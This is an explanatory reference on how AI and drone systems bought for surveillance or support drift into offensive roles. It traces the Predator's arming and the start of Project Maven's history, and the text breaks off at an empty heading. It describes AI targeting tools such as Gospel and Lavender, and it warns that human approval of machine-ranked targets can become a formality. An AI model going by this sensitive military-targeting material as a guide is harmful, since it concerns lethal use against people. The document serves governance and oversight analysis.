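# How AI and drone systems built for support work become offensive systems through upgrades, and how to check it

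## What it means for a support system to become an offensive one

Armed forces buy support systems for work such as filming from drones, sorting satellite images, and suggesting where to send fuel or patrols. An offensive system takes a direct part in an attack by carrying the weapon, steering it, or choosing what it hits. A support system can become an offensive one after delivery, sometimes years later and without anyone having decided that it should. For example, a camera drone can be fitted with missiles, or an image-sorting program can start to send coordinates to artillery.

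Much of this technology is dual-use: it serves both civilian and military ends, or both support and attack. AI is an extreme case. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, borrows the analyst Paul Scharre's comparison of AI with electricity or the internal combustion engine, which power many different machines. The survey's examples include Clearview AI, which scraped some 10 billion images from the internet to build a face-recognition system and offered it to Ukraine. According to the survey, likely uses there include identifying the dead, screening people at checkpoints and picking out enemy combatants. The same software can therefore help a family bury a relative and pick out a combatant, who may then be shot.

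### The kill chain, and who controls what

Militaries describe an attack as a sequence called the kill chain. The Mitchell Institute (2023), a US air-power think tank, lists its steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. US airmen have used this model since the late 1990s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Finding means detecting a possible target, fixing means pinpointing its position, and tracking means following it as it moves. The "target" step involves the most work. Under the U.S. Air Force's targeting doctrine of November 2021, staff check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to bystanders, match a weapon to the effect they want and obtain approval. In the "engage" step, they confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator. Assessing means measuring the result, which may lead to a second attack.

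A sighting can lead to a strike in about an hour. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts a supposed sighting of Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a crater.

Only one of the six steps in the kill chain involves firing a weapon. The other five consist of watching, sorting, calculating and advising, which is the work people buy support systems to do. A support system may therefore be part of the kill chain from its first day, and a fairly small change can move it further along the chain.

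How much a person controls is a separate matter. Under remote control, a person operates the machine from somewhere else. Under automation, a machine runs a fixed routine when a set condition occurs, as a thermostat does. The think tank TRENDS Research & Advisory describes an autonomous system as one that perceives its surroundings, decides and acts for some purpose with little or no direct human input. There is no sharp line between automation and autonomy, and one machine can combine all three kinds of control. For example, a drone may fly itself home while a person controls its weapon. Calling a drone "autonomous" is therefore vague unless the writer specifies which function is autonomous.

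US policy avoids most of this difficulty by classifying weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets an operator has selected, though it may find, track and prioritise targets and steer itself through the final approach. The operator may select a group of targets, but it must be a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than all tanks of a given model.

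People often say a human is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for approval and "on the loop" if the human supervises and can intervene. Neither set of terms covers every case clearly. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the operator selected.

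The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same way and explains why the definition matters. After activation, sensor inputs and a generalised target profile trigger the strike, so the user cannot determine in advance whom it will hit (ICRC, 2026). The American wording dates from January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, so anyone applying the definitions should check for a newer text.

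### Six roles

These definitions start with the weapon, which is late for anyone trying to catch a change while it is happening. The following scale starts earlier and places a system by the most consequential thing it does. The scale is a working tool made for this reference and has no official standing.

1. Observe. An unarmed drone sends video to a soldier's screen.
2. Identify. Face-recognition software at a checkpoint matches a traveller to a name.
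3. Recommend. Gospel, an Israeli program, processes drone footage and intercepted communications and proposes buildings and other structures to strike.
4. Cue or guide a weapon. A "last mile" module from the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones keeps a small attack drone on its target after jamming cuts the pilot's link.
5. Carry a weapon that a person releases. A pilot at a distant base fires a missile from a drone.
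6. Select and engage without further human input. The Phalanx gun, a ship's last defence against incoming missiles, has run the whole engagement by itself since it entered service in 1980, as Sari (2026) notes.

Steps 1 to 3 are support roles and steps 4 to 6 are offensive ones, although step 3 is debatable. A higher step does not necessarily mean a more dangerous system. A program at step 3 that proposes hundreds of targets may contribute to far more deaths than a single armed drone at step 5, and Phalanx, at step 6, mostly protects sailors.

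Sources disagree on how many weapons have reached step 6 in open battle. Just Security cites the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly find and strike targets with no operator involved. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, judges in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. In August, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people.

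### Drift

Drift here means that a system moves from a support role to an offensive one through several changes, and nobody reviews any of those changes as a decision about the whole move.

Suppose an army buys a camera on a mast to watch the fence around a base. In the second year, the supplier adds software that labels people and vehicles. In the third, an update ranks them by threat. In the fourth, an engineer links the ranking to the mortar battery so that coordinates arrive without retyping. Each change passes some review, such as a software test, a privacy check, or a certificate that the two systems can exchange data. This is drift if no one with authority ever asked whether the base should have a targeting system. If the commander had looked at the whole history in the fourth year and approved the link, it would not be drift, even with identical equipment. The term refers only to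 the gap in review, so a system that results from drift may still be lawful and even wise.

Openly deciding to build a weapon therefore doesn't count as a support system becoming an offensive one, however alarming the weapon. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, with image-recognition software that can lock on to fixed targets in an emergency without operator intervention. People may object to the missile, but it was a weapon from the start, and the decision to build it was made openly. A government can also decide openly to arm a system partway through its life.

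In machine learning, "concept drift" means a model's loss of accuracy when the world stops resembling the data it learned from. Wood and colleagues give an example from aircraft maintenance. In a war of attrition, commanders may want only the most basic upkeep for aircraft they expect to lose soon, and an algorithm trained on peacetime schedules might handle that badly, even though its job has not changed. This report uses "drift" to mean a change in the software's job, which can happen even when the software works perfectly. Such a change can also make the software less accurate in ways that earlier tests would not have revealed, because AI systems tend to fail on tasks and in settings they were not designed for.

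### Four ways a role can change

New hardware is the easiest change to see, because someone has to install it and there is usually an invoice. The standard example is the Predator, a US surveillance drone that later carried missiles.

New software can also turn a support system into an offensive one, without any visible change to the hardware. Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began by labelling objects in drone video, changed in this way. In a more extreme example of a software upgrade, the German company Helsing installed an AI system called Centaur in an existing Gripen E fighter and gave it full control of flight and air combat against a second, piloted Gripen, with a human on board to supervise the test. The Gripen was already a weapon, so this was not a change from support to attack, but it shows how far software alone can shift control without changing the airframe.

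Connecting a support system to a weapons system changes what its output can cause. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, is an example. According to CSIS, it began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. Later applications added tools to keep drones out of each other's way, friend-or-foe identification and live video with AI analysis. Integration with TOPAZ, a Polish artillery system, came only after these were working. With that link, a position that once only informed soldiers can also be used to direct artillery fire. CSIS's history covers Delta's features but not how they were approved, so it leaves open whether the change was drift or a series of deliberate wartime choices.

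The remaining route is to use an unchanged system in a new way. This is the hardest route to catch because an engineer comparing this year's version with last year's will find no difference. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages targets by itself. The Altius drones made by the US company Anduril can carry out a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target. According to Just Security, they remain semi-autonomous largely because of a choice about how to run them, and a new order could reverse that choice.

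The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, may be an example of a support system that became an offensive one. Its manufacturer, STM, says that a human operator fully performs its strike missions. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. STM disputes that conclusion.

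### Software that fires nothing

Decision-support systems are the hardest to place on any scale of this kind. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) defines them as computer tools that provide information for a decision, whether by describing a situation, predicting what comes next or recommending an action. The decision itself is left to a person. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farmer for a fighter attacks the farmer unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software harms the farmer only if somebody believes the output and acts on it.

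Governments rely on that difference. Israel maintains that a human always approves a strike proposed by Gospel, and has likened the system to a glorified spreadsheet. A related Israeli program, Lavender, scores individuals using phone metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Before an officer approves a name from such a list, the ranking has already influenced which names the officer sees and which get attention. People also tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, which is called automation bias, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a passive approver.

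CSIS proposes treating kill-chain software as a weapon system in its own right. It would define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without a human, whether the agent is in a munition or is the software that commands one. The same paper argues for faster US adoption of such software, so the proposal is not a call for restraint. Like the old definition, the new one excludes software that recommends actions for an officer to approve, even if the officer approves everything. In practice, the important factors are the software's settings, what it connects to, and whether the approval is real. Blanchard and Bruun make a similar point when they urge policymakers to look at how a system operates in a given use.

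Evidence about one kind of system is also a poor guide to another, which is the main argument of *Stop Saying "AI"*. Wood and colleagues compare Clearview's face recognition with software from the company Primer that transcribes and summarises Russian radio traffic. Bias related to how people look is a serious worry for the first but hardly arises for the second, which may instead misread a harmless local expression as suspicious. They worry that people will hand over the decision of who might die to target-recommending software, while their concern about weapons with "last mile" autonomy is mostly reliability. Hanwha advertises that the Cheongeom missile's software learned from more than 800,000 frames, which the paper calculates is between 3.7 and 9.3 hours of footage at ordinary film and computer frame rates. That is a good reason to doubt the missile, but it isn't evidence about whether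 a program that searches policy documents is reliable.

When a system changes role, each step along the scale can make earlier safety evidence irrelevant. A test showing that software labels trucks correctly doesn't show whether tired officers will question its list of trucks to bomb. Wood and colleagues advise naming the exact system, but for reasons of length they set aside the context in which it operates. Much of the change happens in that context, so the exact use should be named as well.

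A checkpoint is a rule that stops a change until someone with authority has reviewed it. Anyone setting one should first record the baseline, a written account of what the system was approved to do, where, with what data and connected to what. They should then trace every later change in hardware, software, connections and use, and find the decision points, where a named person or body could have refused the change or imposed conditions. That history helps in setting triggers, which are changes defined in advance that require a new review. Where the arrangement relies on human approval, someone has to test whether that approval still affects the outcome. Because a system can be put to a new use without being changed, the owner and the supplier also have to limit what it may do and keep monitoring it after delivery.

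## Tracing a hardware history: the Predator drone

The Predator was first used in war in 1995, as an unarmed camera aircraft, and fired its first missile in combat six years later. Its history is unusually easy to trace because several officers kept their papers and a journalist, Richard Whittle, spent years collecting them. Most people who have to trace a system will have far less evidence. Whittle's *Predator's Big Safari* (2011) draws on interviews and Air Force briefings, and the National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014) presents fifteen sets of documents that he gathered for a later book.

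The method is a table with one row for each change. Each row records the date, what changed, the reason people gave at the time, who approved it, what it cost, the questions not asked, and the system's place on the six-step role scale. Refusals and reversals also get rows, since it helps to know why a refusal did not last. "Not asked" means only that the published documents and accounts don't show anyone raising the question before the change went ahead. Somebody may have raised it in a memo that is still classified.

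### A camera aircraft with room for more

The baseline for tracing the Predator's history is a memo of July 12, 1993, in which John Deutch, a senior Pentagon official, ordered a new drone. President Clinton had complained that nobody could find the Serb artillery shelling Sarajevo. The drone had to fly 500 miles, stay over an area for at least 24 hours and send back pictures by satellite while carrying 400 to 500 pounds of sensors. General Atomics, a company near San Diego, developed the Predator from its GNAT 750 reconnaissance drone. The Predator first flew in July 1994 and, according to a short profile by Dudney and Boyne, was flying reconnaissance over Bosnia by 1995. A set of four aircraft with ground equipment cost $40 million in 1997 dollars, according to the US Air Force's *RQ-/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2001).

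Deutch asked for sensors, but the aircraft could carry other things. Thomas Cassidy, who ran the company's aircraft business, told Whittle that he and his colleagues had thought about weapons from the earliest days, and the wings already had attachment points for loads of up to 100 pounds each. In 1988 the company had exhibited a flying bomb called Predator, which it later abandoned. A baseline copied from the buyer's requirement would have missed all of this, so it is worth also recording what a system could carry or connect to.

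The one formal restriction concerned the Navy-run joint office that managed the Predator's development. According to *Hellfire Meets Predator*, an extract from Whittle's book in Air & Space Magazine, Congress had given that office authority over "nonlethal" drones only. It did so because the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had made the legality of armed drones doubtful.

On April 9, 1996, Defense Secretary William Perry put the Air Force in charge of operating and maintaining the Predator and left development and purchasing with the Navy. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, had campaigned for the aircraft. He told Whittle he did so because his last reconnaissance jets were retiring, but Macdonald and Schneider, in *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, a podcast series on military drones, list him among leaders who had played with the idea of arming it.

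In 1998 the Pentagon also moved development to an Air Force office called Big Safari. Since the 1950s this office had bought and modified special-purpose aircraft, often in secret, and its purpose was to do so quickly. It was exempt from most of the requirement studies, risk assessments, design phases, rounds of testing and formal reviews that an ordinary weapons program goes through. Its staff aimed for "the 80 percent solution" and called the remaining paperwork "administrivia".

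The 1998 transfer probably mattered more than the better-known 1996 takeover. It moved the Predator from an office that could handle only non-lethal drones to one that skipped most reviews. Whittle describes the whole episode as a contest over which service would control the aircraft, and he mentions no one asking whether the non-lethal restriction should move with it.

In 1996 Representative Curt Weldon got $10 million into the House defence bill to test guided weapons and a laser designator on the Predator or one of two other drones, calling weapons "the next logical step". The Pentagon opposed the idea, and House and Senate negotiators dropped the funding. That did not ban arming drones, and when the Air Force ordered the laser designator three years later, nobody went back to Congress about it, according to Whittle's account.

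### Three weeks to fit a laser

In the spring of 1999, NATO was bombing Serbian forces over Kosovo. Most pilots had to stay above 15,000 feet to avoid Serbian missiles, and they struggled to find targets from that height. Predators flew below the cloud and found many, but only controllers at a headquarters in Vicenza, Italy, could see the video, and they tried to guide pilots to the targets by radio. Pilots recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Predator Grew Teeth* (2009) that controllers would use a building with an orange roof as a landmark when every roof in sight was orange.

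General John Jumper, then commander of US air forces in Europe, suggested a laser designator, which puts a spot of laser light on a target so that another aircraft can find and hit it. On April 14 the Air Force's acquisition office ordered Big Safari to fit one within three weeks. The team used equipment the Navy had bought for its helicopters, and had a modified Predator marking targets on a test range a day before the deadline. The aircraft then broke its nose gear on landing, which delayed the work by another eight days. On June 2 a Predator crew over Kosovo marked a building where a Serbian military vehicle was hidden, and an A-10 attack aircraft bombed it. Serbia accepted peace terms the next day.

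On the role scale, the Predator crossed from support to attack at this point. An aircraft that had observed (step 1) now guided a weapon (step 4), some twenty months before one fired a missile of its own. The controllers in Vicenza had been trying to do the same thing by voice before the laser made it work, so one could argue that the role changed before the hardware did.

Everyone involved seems to have treated the laser as an urgent wartime fix. Air Combat Command, which managed the Predator fleet, would not take responsibility for operating the two modified aircraft, so Big Safari kept them in its own inventory and borrowed crews to fly them. After the war, the command removed the lasers and stored them because they were not an official Predator requirement.

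In effect this enforced the baseline, and for a few months the Predator was again limited to surveillance. The enforcement was weak because nobody had decided that Predators should not guide weapons, so there was no argument to overturn when someone senior objected. Jumper took over Air Combat Command in February 2000, asked what had happened to the lasers and was furious at the answer. A speaker quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine blamed "the tyranny of our acquisition process". By October 2001 the Air Force planned to put a designator on every new Predator it bought.

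### The order to arm it

On May 1, 2000, Jumper's headquarters wrote to Air Force headquarters and other commands that the idea of the Predator as "just a reconnaissance surveillance target acquisition asset" "no longer applies". The command would use the aircraft to find and mark targets, and was also moving ahead with arming drones. Jumper called arming them "the next logical step", using Weldon's phrase. He wanted to do so because targets in Kosovo had escaped while one aircraft watched them and another tried to find them. The project was not secret, but only the trade press paid attention.

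On June 21 Colonel Robert Dehnert briefed Jumper on three possible weapons. Two were years from production. The third was the Hellfire, an anti-tank missile that the Army already had in the thousands, and Dehnert estimated that integrating it would cost $485,000. In mid-July he returned with a nine-month plan for $1.3 million and a riskier three-month plan for $1.5 million. Jumper told the team to do both and gave them $3 million, about six times the estimate that had made arming look trivial. Dehnert had also presented the project as a demonstration that a Predator could be armed, and officials were still calling it a demonstration sixteen months later.

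Later recollections make this part of the story neater than it was. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's 2009 version, Jumper was first told the work would take five years and $15 million, he offered three months and $3 million, and the aircraft was ready in 61 days. The documents show that seven months passed between his July decision and the first missile launch in flight. The magazine also ties his request to film of Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, but no Predator flew over Afghanistan until September 2000, four months after the May message. Whittle suspected in 2011 that White House pressure over bin Laden caused the sudden hurry that summer. This is possible, since officials were already discussing such flights, but it would explain the deadline and not the decision. Anyone filling in the "reason" column should work from documents of the time and check that the reason already existed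 when the decision was made.

### Telling Congress

Dehnert's June briefing had named two legal obstacles. One was a budget rule that requires a military service to get approval from Congress for a "new start" before it spends money on something its earlier budget justifications did not mention. Members of Congress had severely criticised the Air Force the year before for failing to get such approvals, so its lawyers were cautious.

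On July 28 the acquisition office told Big Safari to begin engineering and analysis but not to touch the aircraft. On August 30 lawyers at Air Force Materiel Command forbade all "touch labor", meaning hands-on work, until the approval arrived, and the whole project stopped for ten days. Congressional leaders gave their approval on about September 21, and the team could then start installing hardware. The rule had delayed hands-on work for about eight weeks, but the engineers spent most of that time on design work they needed to do anyway. The National Security Archive describes the obstacle as easily overcome.

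On July 11, 2001, Congress was told about the project again when the Air Force wrote to ten key members that it was moving $2.275 million from other programs "to complete the Hellfire demonstration". The Air Force explained that it would modify two more aircraft to develop tactics for firing weapons from drones. The same day, Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, sent a memo asking for Predators "capable of being armed" to be in Afghanistan by September 1. The Archive judges that the money was really for a possible mission to kill bin Laden.

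The matching dates make that hard to dispute. A member who read the letter carefully would have learned what the Air Force was going to do to the aircraft and how much it would cost, but would have misunderstood why. The notification rule worked as written both times, but it relied on the applicant to describe the purpose.

### Was an armed Predator a cruise missile?

The other obstacle, the INF Treaty, could have ended the project. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all land-based ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes that the ban covered conventional as well as nuclear warheads but left out missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle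 that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it covered those that were "a weapon-delivery vehicle".

Read literally, the definition covers an armed Predator. The aircraft has no crew, has an engine and wings, and takes off from the ground. Lopez, a reporter for Flight International, noted at the time that its range fell within the limits. The unarmed version fell outside the definition because it delivered no weapon. The version with the laser didn't deliver one either, which may be why the question never came up in 1999.

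The State Department's general counsel took the literal view. On September 8, 2000, Colonel James Clark, an Air Force staff officer who had worked on the Kosovo laser, forwarded a senior general a warning that the opinion would be a "serious setback" for the Predator and for later armed drones. Later that month Jumper wrote to the chief of staff, General Michael Ryan, that they should not allow the opinion "to stand or to ripen", and Ryan agreed.

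Until the lawyers settled the matter, Big Safari could not attach a missile to a complete aircraft. The engineers therefore removed the wings and tested the connections with the aircraft in pieces, which technically complied with the instruction. By October 17 they had no work left to do. The Air Force had planned to start flight tests on November 17, but that date slipped. The wait lasted nine and a half weeks, until December 22, about fifteen weeks after Clark's plea for help.

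According to the Archive, the outcome changed because of an intervention by Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, who had been at the State Department when the United States negotiated the treaty. Clarke argued that the Predator was not a cruise missile because it had no warhead and was a platform with landing gear, designed to return. That argument is sensible, since few people would call an aircraft a missile because it carries one. But the treaty's wording refers to delivering weapons, and a lawyer applying it strictly could have reached the opposite conclusion. Censors removed the official reasoning from the public copy of the decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether Clarke's argument persuaded the reviewers.

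The decision is public, and it is narrower than later descriptions of it. In the US Department of Defense's *Compliance Certification of Predator Tests and the DARPA/USAF X-45A* (2000), Under Secretary Jacques Gansler certified the "Predator weapons test plans as briefed" to three treaty review groups. Any change that might raise concerns had to go back to those groups, and a covering memo gave the stationing of armed drones in Europe as an example. Ten months later, when the aircraft was already at war, an official told reporters in the US Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2001) that "the weaponized Predator is fully compliant" with the treaty. The review groups may have met again in between, but neither document mentions it. On the published record, a clearance for some tests was extended to the weapon itself without another review.

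### Who takes the shot?

While the lawyers argued about missiles, unarmed Predators began flying over Afghanistan. The White House had pressed the idea on a reluctant CIA, which agreed to contribute $2 million to a 60-day trial. An Air Force crew controlled the aircraft by satellite from a base in Germany. On September 7 and 28, 2000, the camera picked up a tall man in white robes at a compound outside Kandahar, and analysts decided he was probably bin Laden.

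The plan had been for submarines to launch cruise missiles at him, but on September 28 none was in position. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, had also written that he would want "more than verified location", because the man might leave before a missile arrived. The sightings gave the CIA a reason to take an interest in the Air Force's project to arm the Predator, in which it had played no part until then, because an aircraft that could both watch and shoot would remove the wait for a cruise missile to arrive.

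The Air Force formed the unit verbally to keep these flights secret. Its written orders are dated January 16, 2001, months after the last flight, so anyone relying on them would put the unit's creation in the wrong year.

The tests went quickly once the treaty question was settled. On February 16, 2001, a Predator in flight launched a missile without a live warhead, and five days later it fired a live one. That spring the CIA paid for a mud-brick building on the test range so that the team could check whether the missile would kill a man inside a house like bin Laden's. Jumper had wanted a weapon for mobile targets like those that had escaped in Kosovo, but the team was now testing it for use against bin Laden.

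The CIA might operate an armed Predator, which raised questions that none of the earlier approvals had addressed. Nobody had ever built a missile system for an agency outside the Defense Department. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told the 9/11 Commission that he had worried about the chain of command, who would take the shot, and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA doing this outside military command. When two of his senior colleagues said they would happily pull the trigger, Tenet was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority to do it.

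The Pentagon and the CIA also disagreed about money. A Predator cost about $3 million, and each thought the other should pay if one was lost. On August 1, 2001, a committee of deputy heads of agencies concluded that the CIA could lawfully use the aircraft to kill bin Laden or one of his deputies, because this would be self-defence and would not break the presidential ban on assassinations. The committee left open who would pay, who would authorise a strike and who would fire. The agency heads discussed who would fire on September 4 but, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 7*, left command and control unresolved.

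The Air Force managers told the Commission's staff that the policy arguments had no effect on their timetable, which depended on technical problems, and that they were "throwing out the books on the normal acquisition process". This separation between policy and engineering is one of the more troubling things in the record. The treaty review had stopped work on the aircraft, but the argument over who could kill with it, which was surely more important, did not. The hardware was nearly ready while the people who would have to use it were still arguing.

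After September 11 they used the armed Predator without a general answer to Tenet's question. Within days a team took three of the drones to Uzbekistan, and an Air Force crew flew them for the CIA from a control station on the agency's grounds in Virginia. On October 7 General Tommy Franks, the military commander of the war, ordered the first strike. The crew had followed the Taliban leader Mullah Omar from his house to a compound, and their missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, supposedly his bodyguards. For that strike, the answer to Tenet's question was that an Air Force crew fired on a military order during a CIA mission.

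### The paperwork catches up

At the Pentagon's background briefing on October 31, more than three weeks after that shot, an Air Force official described arming the Predator as "demonstrations and experiments" whose data would help with future combat aircraft. He declined to discuss operations. In December Jumper, by then chief of staff, approved a formal requirement to fit Hellfires to every Predator, and Congress voted $167.6 million to equip the fleet and add four aircraft. In its annual report of February 2002, the Pentagon's testing office judged the Predator "not operationally effective or suitable", based on trials in October 2000.

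In 2002 the Air Force changed the Predator's designation from RQ-1 to MQ-1, replacing the R for reconnaissance with an M for multi-role. The Predator had first fired a missile about a year earlier and first guided a bomb three years earlier, so someone relying on the name alone would date its change of role too late.

Set out as a trace, the history looks like this.

| Date | What changed | Reason given at the time | Who approved | Cost | What nobody asked | Role step |
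|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Unarmed flights over Bosnia | Finding artillery and troops | Deutch, by his 1993 memo | $40 million for a set of four aircraft | What else the wing attachments could carry | 1 |
| April 1996 | Air Force takes over operations | Retirement of reconnaissance jets | Perry | No figure published | Whether a new operator would want new uses | 1 |
| 1996 | Proposal to test weapons on a drone, refused | "The next logical step" | House in favour; joint negotiators against | $10 million proposed | Who must agree if the idea comes back | 1 |
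| April 1998 | Development moves to Big Safari | Faster improvement | Gansler, after Congress ordered the transfer | No figure published | Whether the "nonlethal" restriction moves too | 1 |
| April–June 1999 | Laser designator | Pilots over Kosovo could not find targets | Air Force acquisition office | No figure published; Navy equipment | Whether guiding bombs is a new role | 4 |
| After July 1999 | Removal of the lasers | Not an official requirement | Air Combat Command | No figure published | Whether Predators should guide weapons at all | 1 |
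| May–July 2000 | Order to add Hellfire | Hitting targets before they move | Jumper, with money from Ryan | $485,000 estimated; $3 million approved | Who else might use it, and on whom | 1, with 5 planned |
| September 2000 | Unarmed search for bin Laden, flown from Germany | Locating him for a cruise missile strike | White House and agency heads | $2 million from the CIA | What the long-distance link would allow later | 1, with 4 intended |
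| February 2001 | First missiles fired in flight | Demonstration | Acquisition office, after congressional and treaty clearance | Part of the $3 million | Whether a clearance for tests covers combat | 5 |
| October 7, 2001 | First shot in combat | War in Afghanistan | Franks | $2.275 million for two more aircraft and tactics | Asked but left open: which agency fires | 5 |
| 2002 | RQ-1 becomes MQ-1 | Reflecting the new role | Air Force | $167.6 million to arm and enlarge the fleet | Whether a fleet needs a review that a demonstration did not | 5 |

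### How far this was drift

The decision to arm the Predator was deliberate. Jumper put it in writing, described it as a change in the aircraft's purpose, and sent it to the people who could have stopped him. Lawyers and congressional leaders then reviewed it, and the lawyers delayed it for months.

By the summer of 2000, three earlier choices had made the Predator easy and cheap to arm. The wings had attachment points. The satellite link that Deutch had wanted for pictures and flight control could also serve a weapon. The laser, chosen in a hurry in April 1999 largely because it was available, was a model that already guided Hellfires from Navy helicopters, so Big Safari found a matching missile when it went looking for one. The first estimate for adding the missile was about 1.2 percent of the price of a set of four Predators. A general could start a project of that size with a phone call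 to the chief of staff, and Jumper did. If the aircraft had needed a new wing, data link and laser, he would have had to argue for a weapon in the budget before the same Congress that had turned Weldon down. The earlier choices greatly reduced the number of people whose agreement he needed, though they did not make arming inevitable (the larger Global Hawk, from the same years, stayed unarmed).

After the decision, the project drifted again, this time in how the drone was used. It began as a way to hit mobile targets, became a way to kill one man, and ended as a fleet. The treaty groups reviewed test plans, Congress reviewed the funding, and the deputies reviewed the legality of killing bin Laden and his lieutenants. No published document shows anyone considering the project as a whole before October 2001.

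Macdonald and Schneider give much more weight to the attacks. In their account, there was strong resistance to arming the Predator until September 11 "changed everything", and James Roche, then Secretary of the Air Force, remembered it the same way. The resistance was real, as Tenet's shows, but a Predator had already fired a live missile in February, and Hadley had asked for armed aircraft by September 1. The attacks changed how soon the United States used the weapon and how many it bought. *Innovation, technology and security*, a thesis on the history of drones before and after the attacks, treats the innovation as an uncertain process with no single decisive moment. This fits the dates better, though it understates the importance of the May 1, 2000 message, which an official who wanted to stop the armed Predator could have fought. It would have been easier to raise the question a year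 earlier, on April 14, 1999, when the order was only for a laser and the Air Force would have lost only borrowed equipment for two aircraft.

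## Tracing a software history: Project Maven

In 2017, Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, was software for labelling objects in drone video. By 2026, a staff officer could use the software that grew out of it to pick a target, choose an aircraft to attack it and send the order. The officer needed no new equipment at the desk. This upgrade therefore left no hardware to trace, unlike the Predator's, which required somebody to buy and install a laser and a missile.

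For software, the tracing table needs an extra column for the kind of change, because most public news about Maven concerns money. A billion-dollar contract may leave the software's job unchanged, while people may start using its labels to choose targets without any new spending. The evidence is also thinner than for the Predator. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the project's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests since shortly after a public controversy in 2018. The article reviews *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose hundreds of interviews supply much of what outsiders know. Kraus suspects that some of her interviewees may have given her a curated view.

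### A memo about drone video

The baseline for this history is the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), a memo that Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, signed on April 26, 2017. Drones were collecting far more video than analysts could watch, so Work set up a team to ease that burden in the campaign against Islamic State, using software for "object detection, classification, and alerts". The department said the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects. Breaking Defense (2017) wrote that this was not "an AI with its finger on the launch button". The software was at step 2, identify, on the role scale.

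In the memo, Work also directed the team to bring similar technology to "other defense intelligence mission areas" once the first releases had succeeded. Someone who records only the first task as the baseline will therefore count many later changes as departures even though Work had approved them in advance. But he approved expansion only within intelligence work, and wrote nothing about matching weapons to targets or sending orders to the people who fire them.

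From the start, a steering group that included the Pentagon's lawyers was to supervise the project's team. The team was to report to Work every month and deliver its software in "90-day sprints". At that pace there would have been about 35 releases by the spring of 2026, and a steering group that reviews each small release may never compare the last with the first.

The team got the early software to special forces in Somalia by the end of 2017, as Work had wanted, but the troops found it useless and disconnected it. They partly changed their minds after an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes during a raid, whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus. According to Inside Story's account of Manson's book, Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the project until late 2021, had two conditions for using AI in war. Humans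 would still make the final decisions about targets, and the laws of war would apply to AI as they do to any other method.

### Google leaves and the work continues

Google was one of Project Maven's first suppliers. In 2018, more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the contract and several engineers resigned, according to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026). Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that restriction less than seven years later.

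This refusal did little to stop Maven. Google's algorithms kept supporting its work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and ended its work on them. Meanwhile, Cukor had asked several organisations, including the data company Palantir and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, to build a single screen for Maven's video, data and detections. Palantir's prototype largely won and became the Maven Smart System.

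Pigman writes that Palantir replaced Google in 2024, while Kraus dates Palantir's work on the prototype to 2018. Pigman's date is probably that of Palantir's first big production contract. Anyone who relied on contract announcements to trace the software's history would make the same mistake and miss six years of development.

One member of the Maven team believed that Google's resistance had led to deaths by delaying better software. Google employees had seen video labelling as a step towards weapons, while officials presented it as help for tired analysts. The employees were right that the work would lead towards weapons, but they could decide only what Google would sell.

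### From labels to targets

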